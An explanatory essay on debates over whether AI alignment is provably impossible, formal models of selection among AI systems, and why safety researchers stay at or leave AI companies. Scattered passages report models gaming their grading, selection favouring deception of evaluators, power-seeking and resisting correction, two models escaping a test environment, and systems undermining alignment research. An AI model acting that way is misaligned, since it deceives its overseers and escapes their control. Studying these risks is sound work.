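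Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, read some of Landry's work and explained why he would not read more. Landry had written that it is "100% possible to know" that aligning such an AI is 100 per cent impossible. Christiano said that people hardly ever make claims like this without a very clear argument, and concluded that "the entire scientific community would probably consider this writing to be crankery". The essay compared its method to Galois theory and Gödel's theorem, but Christiano found no mathematics in it that could support the conclusion. It also cited limits on what a computer can decide about programs, which he thought were at best an allegory for the real problem. He added that if unpredictable long-term effects made something unsafe, having a child would be unsafe too.

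Ellen was disappointed that Christiano had judged years of work by one overview essay, and thought that an outline of Gödel's theorem would have been received the same way. Ellen replied that a child needs the same conditions as other people and stops growing at adult size, whereas self-sufficient machinery needs different conditions and can keep expanding. He also complained of a double standard, because nobody had demanded a proof when Christiano wrote that it "feels" as if it should be possible to avoid the worst misalignment. Ellen thinks the burden of proof is on the people who want to build the machines.

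He has a point about the burden of proof, but it is an argument for caution and is just as strong without step five. The comparison with Gödel is weaker, because Gödel published a proof that other mathematicians could check. Christiano had not dismissed the question, and said he was very interested in an impossibility argument of this type. Another reader read about 50 pages by Landry and found them reasonably coherent, but oddly worded and far too confident.

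Christiano rejects Landry's argument, but in November 2026 he said that the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high. He worries that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. If he is right, a takeover could happen long before evolution among machine parts had time to matter.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $170,000 for Landry's formal reasoning, and Ellen reported that a researcher was working with the futurist Anders Sandberg to put a model of uncontainable AI into mathematical notation. One sceptic who read the proposal expected a respectable paper whose proof would be only slightly relevant to AI, because its premises would be too strong.

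Sandberg and Landry were on the programme of Limits to Control, a three-day workshop at the University of Louisville in June 2025. Sandberg planned to ask whether any of the known theoretical limits to control "actually tell us anything". Other participants were to present a logical framework for alignment and toy models of how control works or fails, and Petillo was to lead a session on explaining the subject better. The organisers hoped the workshop would lead to a summary report, a list of open questions and papers, but no paper proving step five appears to have resulted.

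### Yampolskiy's weaker claim

The workshop's best-known guest was Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who has collected dozens of impossibility results that may apply to AI. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), for instance, cites the physicist David Wolpert, who proved limits on what any device can infer about the world and concluded that these limits also apply to control.

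*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down guests' arguments about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast. Yampolskiy's central premise is that controlling a superintelligence forever would be like building a perpetual motion machine. Developers would have to write the most complex software ever made without bugs and keep it that way for a century or more, because nobody could correct a mistake that caused extinction. He argues that formal verification, or proving mathematically that a program does what it should, never gives complete certainty, least of all for a program that rewrites itself and can store parts of its code elsewhere.

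Most of this supports the claim that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. Ellen himself distinguishes uncontainability, where nobody can guarantee that the risk stays below some acceptable level, from convergence, where the risk rises towards certainty. The nine steps are an argument for convergence. Yampolskiy's premises support only uncontainability, which is also true of many things people build. Uncontainability is still a serious problem when the possible failure is extinction, but how serious depends on the size of the risk, which a lack of guarantees doesn't establish.

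Koçak and colleagues compare Yampolskiy with Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks such fears are exaggerated. LeCun expects breakthroughs to spread quickly through the industry and countermeasures to follow, as spam filters followed spam. Both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will advance and whether people can recover from failures. More evidence could help with both questions, but an argument that alignment is logically impossible would make that evidence irrelevant.

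In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy also writes that even without a conclusive proof, one can defend the weaker claim that aligning a powerful AI safely is difficult. He notes that pessimism may discourage researchers and draw resources away from safety, and that criticism of particular approaches would be more useful to researchers than doubts about control in general.

### Recent formal work

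Several researchers have recently published mathematical models of selection among AI systems or of the limits of training them, but none proves step five.

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models AI systems that design their own successors. If y(t) lists how many copies of each program exist at time t, then

y(t + 1) = QF y(t).

F contains each program's fitness, which here means the computing resources that people give to its descendants, and Q contains the probability that one program designs another. Biological mutations are small and mostly random, but an AI could replace its whole design in one generation. Harris proves that average fitness then need not rise and can even fall to zero, so step four is less obvious than it looks. Fitness does rise to the highest reachable value if it has an upper bound and every program has at least some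 minimum chance of producing a line of descendants just like itself.

Harris also shows that if fooling human evaluators adds to a program's fitness, selection will favour deception along with real ability. Campaigners can fairly cite this as a warning. But Harris assumes that humans decide which programs reproduce, and suggests replacing human judgement with objective tests to reduce the danger. In Ellen's scenario, humans no longer control which programs reproduce, and the selection happens among the parts of one system.

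Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, come closer to Ellen's scenario. In their model, an AI system that helps humans gives up a fraction c of the resources it could have used to copy itself. In each cycle there is a probability p of a failure that hits all related systems at once, after which humans restore those that have helped them. If humans always recognise the helpful systems but give them no other reward, selection favours a share of helpful behaviour equal to

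f = p/c − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H),

or zero if the result is negative, and one if it is above one. Here h_A is the AI's capacity to restore itself and h_H is the humans' capacity to restore it. With p = 0.02, c = 0.1 and an AI that cannot restore itself, f is 0.2. Once the AI's own capacity reaches about a fifth of the humans', f falls to zero. If humans also reward helpful systems in normal times, by enough to cover the cost of helping, selection favours full alignment.

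Lo and Zhao find that when AI can grow quickly without human help, alignment can disappear and the human population can fall to zero. Their result is the closest in the recent literature to Ellen's conclusion. However, they assume that systems serving only themselves harm humans. Their model also leaves out any controller inside the AI that finds and removes harmful variants, so it cannot show that every such controller must fail. They call lasting cooperation neither inevitable nor impossible.

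In Lo and Zhao's simulations, the AI population typically took between 600 and 2,200 AI generations after human control ended to come close to the behaviour that selection favoured. If 50 AI generations pass in each human generation, that is very roughly 300 to 1,300 years. Alignment erodes much faster under other assumptions. If helping uses 5 per cent of a system's resources and humans treat all systems alike, the ratio of fully aligned systems to selfish ones falls to about 8 per cent of its starting value within a single human generation. Lo and Zhao offer these figures as illustrations, since nobody yet knows the real values.

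Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue for a different kind of limit. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Developers can train a model only on a proxy for what they want, and training never satisfies even the proxy perfectly. If extreme values are more common in the gap between proxy and goal than in the goal itself, training harder can eventually make the model worse by the developers' own standards. Mathematicians have proved this for particular families of probability distributions. Maier and colleagues think that this is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, and that nobody can tell in advance when harder training will start to make a model worse.

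They expect a model pushed past that point to seek power and resist correction. This is instrumental convergence, which is unrelated to evolution among machine parts. They propose stopping training early or restricting a model's capacity. That supports a halt to training more capable systems, but it also implies that systems below the limit can be safe enough to use.

People can share the evolutionary worry and still stay in research. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argued that competition would probably make AI systems selfish and weaken human control over them. He still thought people could thwart this process now that they were aware of it, and his first recommendation was to support AI safety research.

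## Why other researchers stayed in technical work

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic after three years in pretraining research there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that he was leaving the industry. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he also called on other staff to rethink their work. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would vest.

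Coxon worked on capabilities, so he is not an example of a safety researcher who lost faith in safety research. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under such commercial pressure, though he did not call it fake. He also thought his colleagues saw the danger but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Two more of its safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*), but all three researchers stayed.

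Dario Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The software blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, compared Coxon's posts with the essay in which Amodei had just called for a slowdown. The two agreed about the danger, but Coxon thought the situation might require a temporary ban on improving models, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

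Hubinger didn't give a reason for staying in the reply. Stanciuc suggests that nobody at these companies thinks they can stop alone without giving the lead to whoever is least worried, but this is a reporter's interpretation. Hubinger's and Coxon's different choices may owe as much to their jobs as to their opinions. A company loses some of its ability to build stronger models when a pretraining researcher quits, but some of its ability to find out what is wrong with them when the head of alignment science does. Two people who agree on how large the risk is and both want to reduce it could therefore make opposite choices.

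Researchers can also leave a company and continue technical work elsewhere. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had come second to products, and then joined Anthropic to continue his alignment research.

### Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

Carlsmith is a philosopher who spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he wrote about whether AI systems might seek power or scheme against their developers. In November 2025 he left to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the document setting out how it should behave. *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) gives an unusually full account of why someone who fears extinction would take such a job.

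He shares most of the campaigners' premises. He thinks the technology has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic itself might play an important part in causing this. He writes that no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that a wiser world would not let any of them build superintelligence with today's knowledge. The only justification he accepts for trying is that someone else would build it anyway. He supports a global halt of the right kind, which he calls capability restraint.

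He went to Anthropic because he thought the work suited his abilities, and because he had written about AI companies from a distance and wanted to see how they operate. He believes Anthropic does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He does not think this alone decides whether he should work there, because he thinks some people do good work inside harmful institutions.

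Carlsmith also acknowledged a strong objection to the job he chose. Most of the danger may come from systems that disobey their instructions, and it is easy to write an instruction not to take over the world. He thought the work was worth trying anyway, and said he would leave if it proved to be a mistake.

Elmore argues that AI companies have captured the researchers who stayed in technical work, and that such work will be useful only after a pause.

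### If no pause comes

Carlsmith doesn't want to rely entirely on a long pause, so he thinks people should also be learning how to make advanced systems safe. In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) developed this argument into a strategy. His first choice, Plan A, is a global pause that would ideally last for decades. Plan C applies if nobody secures one. Under it, the companies that take alignment seriously would try to be ahead, then pause together for as long as their lead allowed. They would spend those months on alignment research, using AI systems just short of superintelligence, and release their own superintelligence just before a less careful rival could.

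Alexander uses "SURA" ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness") for the view that careful companies should stop even if others keep racing, and that their employees who worry about extinction should quit, whether they work on capabilities or alignment. He thinks this wrecks Plan C and does little for Plan A. If all those employees leave, people who don't share their worry will be running the last months of the race.

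Vitalik Buterin (2026) replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* that building dangerous AI quickly so that the good side gets there first is still acceleration. He thought the plan was in practice the same as the one openly nationalistic technologists recommend. In a reply quoted by Pace (2026) in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander repeated that his first choice was a mutual pause that included governments and his second was a pause among willing companies. He accepted that the companies might fail to agree on one.

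The lead may also be very short. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month. If that is right, alignment researchers would have a few weeks under Plan C to solve a problem that Hubinger says nobody has a plan for.

Someone could accept all of these objections to companies racing and still want good safety researchers inside the companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, rejects most of Alexander's essay but agrees that a pause may well not happen and that people should prepare for that. He does not think this means any particular person should stay. The world needs both plans, but one person or group can work on either.

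Some critics say that alignment research itself makes things worse. *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (Halberstadt, 2026) summarises their case before arguing against it. They argue that a company cannot sell a model that misbehaves too badly, so research that makes today's models behave lets it release them sooner, even if the methods will fail on superintelligence. They also say the research prevents alarming but survivable accidents that might persuade governments to act. Defenders reply that the research may at least make the next generation or two of models safe to use, and that those models could then speed up alignment research.

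The argument about accidents depends on an accident serious enough to move governments but mild enough to recover from, and on those governments responding with a pause. The argument about faster releases is stronger because it depends only on ordinary commercial behaviour.

Even a successful pause would need research. Carlsmith points out that many proposed pauses are meant to allow time for research, and PauseAI's would end only when it was safe to resume, which someone would have to establish. This is compatible with Elmore's claim that technical work becomes useful after a pause, so she and Carlsmith disagree partly about timing. The timing matters more if the pause is short. If a neglected field needed three years to train people and become productive, that would use up half of a six-year pause but only a tenth of a thirty-year one. So people who expect a short or fragile pause have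 more reason to keep the research going now.

### Who else would do the work

A good alignment researcher may be a poor lobbyist. Elmore's career shows that a campaigner can manage without training in machine learning, but it doesn't show that people with that training would campaign well. Carlsmith appeals to personal fit when he says his background especially suits him to working on Claude's character. The counterargument is that he should compare himself with whoever would otherwise have the job.

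We can write that comparison down. Let v be the safety value of what a person would do in a job, v′ the value of what the next candidate would do, and a the value of the person's best alternative. Taking the job is better if

v − v′ > a.

Halberstadt tells people not to refuse alignment jobs at AI companies, because someone just as talented but indifferent to extinction will take them. The commenter RationalElf pointed out that this could support the opposite conclusion. If the replacement would do equally good work, taking the job adds nothing, and the person would do more good by doing anything useful elsewhere.

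Halberstadt answered that the replacement would be just as talented but would work on whatever helped the company release its current model, so v′ would be lower. He was also addressing people whose alternative was a job outside AI safety, like his own, so for them a was close to zero. He told anyone with a more useful safety job to keep it.

RationalElf thought that some alignment jobs at leading companies go unfilled or go to noticeably weaker candidates, which makes v − v′ larger. But he suspected that staff at METR, which tests AI models, and Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, reduce the risk of extinction more per person than most companies' alignment teams do. Those organisations are also short of talent, and only people who care about the risk are likely to fill their jobs. For someone considering pause advocacy, a is the campaigner's value in the leverage formula, and it is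 no easier to estimate here.

Another problem with the argument from replacement is that it would also justify pretraining research, because a company can replace a pretraining researcher too. Halberstadt raises this problem himself and admits that he has no clear-cut answer, except that capabilities research is obviously bad and alignment research is at worst a borderline case. So the fact that someone else would do the job can justify taking it only if the work is worth doing, which critics of alignment research deny.

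### Credibility, influence and capture

Technical standing can make a public warning more credible. Defenders of technical careers cite Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and signed the 2023 pause letter, and Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety published the statement on extinction risk. Politicians would find these researchers harder to dismiss than a campaigner without their publications.

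Coxon had no such standing, yet more than 100 million people viewed his post within days. By Lichtenberg's count, Leike's resignation post got 6.1 million views, and one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, got about a million. Lichtenberg thinks Coxon benefited from timing, because most Americans had turned against data centres earlier in the year. He adds that such surges can start almost by chance, as people repeat a claim because others are repeating it.

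paddo puts Coxon's reach down to the senior people who publicly agreed with him while still employed at the companies. If so, Hubinger may have helped the campaigners more by staying and agreeing than he would have by resigning too. One episode cannot separate these explanations. Geoffrey Hinton, moreover, left Google in 2023 in order to speak freely, and people still listened to him. Credibility may be a good reason to have done technical work, but people don't lose all of it when they stop.

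Insiders may also influence what a company does. Carlsmith argues that a leading AI company is well placed to do useful things such as setting good standards for the industry, sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation. Several of these would make a pause easier to achieve. CA23 considers Anthropic's strategy deeply flawed but still thinks the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Carlsmith distrusts any plan that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing at crippling cost to its business, and a pause would impose such a cost.

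The claim that companies capture their safety staff is partly about money. One of Carlsmith's readers estimated that Anthropic offers its mid-level engineers and researchers about $550,000, more than five times the annual rate that Elmore asked for when she began campaigning. Another reader asked why someone who would help judge whether Claude was safe should hold shares that might lose value if he said it wasn't. Carlsmith agreed that this was a real conflict of interest. He planned to accept the equity for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own security and freedom, and to keep reconsidering. An Anthropic employee wrote that the value of their shares hardly affected their decisions, and that having a prestigious job and the people around them biased them more. A reader replied that people don't notice everything that influences them.

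As a precaution, Carlsmith published his views before he started at Anthropic, so readers can check later whether they have changed. Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely about AI in general if he makes clear that he speaks for himself. He accepted that he was adding to the concentration of safety researchers at one company, which may encourage groupthink and make people reluctant to criticise it.

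The events of September 2026 count against capture, if capture means that staff stay silent. Hubinger said publicly that his employer had no plan for the problem he is paid to solve. But staff can speak freely without changing what the company does. Another of Carlsmith's readers had noticed that many Anthropic employees seemed to share his views on superintelligence, but the company's lobbying did not appear to reflect them. Amodei's call for a slowdown has since narrowed that gap, though he still rules out a halt to training.

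### Evidence from current models

People who stay in technical work need some reason to think it achieves something. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Hubinger, who posts on LessWrong as evhub, wrote that most current language models were pretty well aligned, but that he remained very worried about future ones.

CA23 writes in Anthropic's defence that its models are obviously less misaligned than OpenAI's in the ordinary ways current systems misbehave. If so, at least some of this misbehaviour is avoidable.

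This doesn't show that safety research caused the better behaviour, because the models may also differ in size, training data, and how often training rewarded bad behaviour. To credit a particular safety method, researchers would have to train the same model with and without it and compare the results. They would also have to check that the better-behaved model had not simply learned to recognise a test.

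The behaviour of current models is even weaker evidence about systems more capable than people. Testers can count misbehaviour only when they recognise it, and they can correct a model's faults only if they survive those faults. Carlsmith expects both conditions to fail. He thinks the best available plan is either to get lucky or to have AI systems short of superintelligence do the alignment research. But people will find it increasingly hard to judge that research, and some of the systems may be trying to undermine it. Thinking the plan through in detail made him more pessimistic. He and Hubinger work on alignment without claiming that it is going well, and their case for staying depends more on the lack of an alternative than on results.

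### Speaking out without leaving

Employees can support a slowdown and keep their jobs. In July 2026 more than 1,100 people at the leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed an open letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg reports that the letter came after two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment.

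Ishual and Mateusz Bagiński want safety staff to go further and publicly back a ban. This would answer one of the strongest complaints about insiders, that the public takes their presence as a sign that the company is safe. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. When a reader asked why Carlsmith had not signed, he said he was unsure what kind of public support should be necessary, and that he might still sign.

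Employees give up less by signing a statement than by resigning, but they put less pressure on their employer. A conditional walk-out pledge, such as the one posted on LessWrong in May 2026, falls between the two, because signatories keep working unless a stated condition is met. Halberstadt similarly advises people who join a company to publish their red lines beforehand, so that friends can hold them to account. He thinks resignations have the most influence when employees coordinate them.

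Choosing the condition is hard. In an interview quoted by one of Carlsmith's readers, Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, said he would want to stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, his decision would depend on whether stopping would persuade governments and other companies to act or merely make them laugh. A pledge that requires clear signs may take effect too late, while one that relies on political judgement lets signatories argue that the moment hasn't come.

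A company could also pause conditionally. Geoffrey Irving, who has done safety research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposes in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that one company stop its capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if its rivals do not follow. This avoids much of Alexander's objection, since a careful company would not drop out of the race for good. Irving concedes that companies rarely act on evidence as ambiguous as a guess about their rivals' response.

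Pause campaigners argued after their conference, PauseCon 2026, over whether their movement should support technical research at all. If Elmore is right that such research becomes useful only after a pause, money and volunteers should go to the campaign first. But some technical work helps bring about a pause, including Krueger's research on chips and tests that give politicians evidence of danger. Seth Herd and a forum user called cousin_it debated the wider choice in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (2026). They revised their statements in private until neither wanted further changes, and by then each had persuaded the other on many points.
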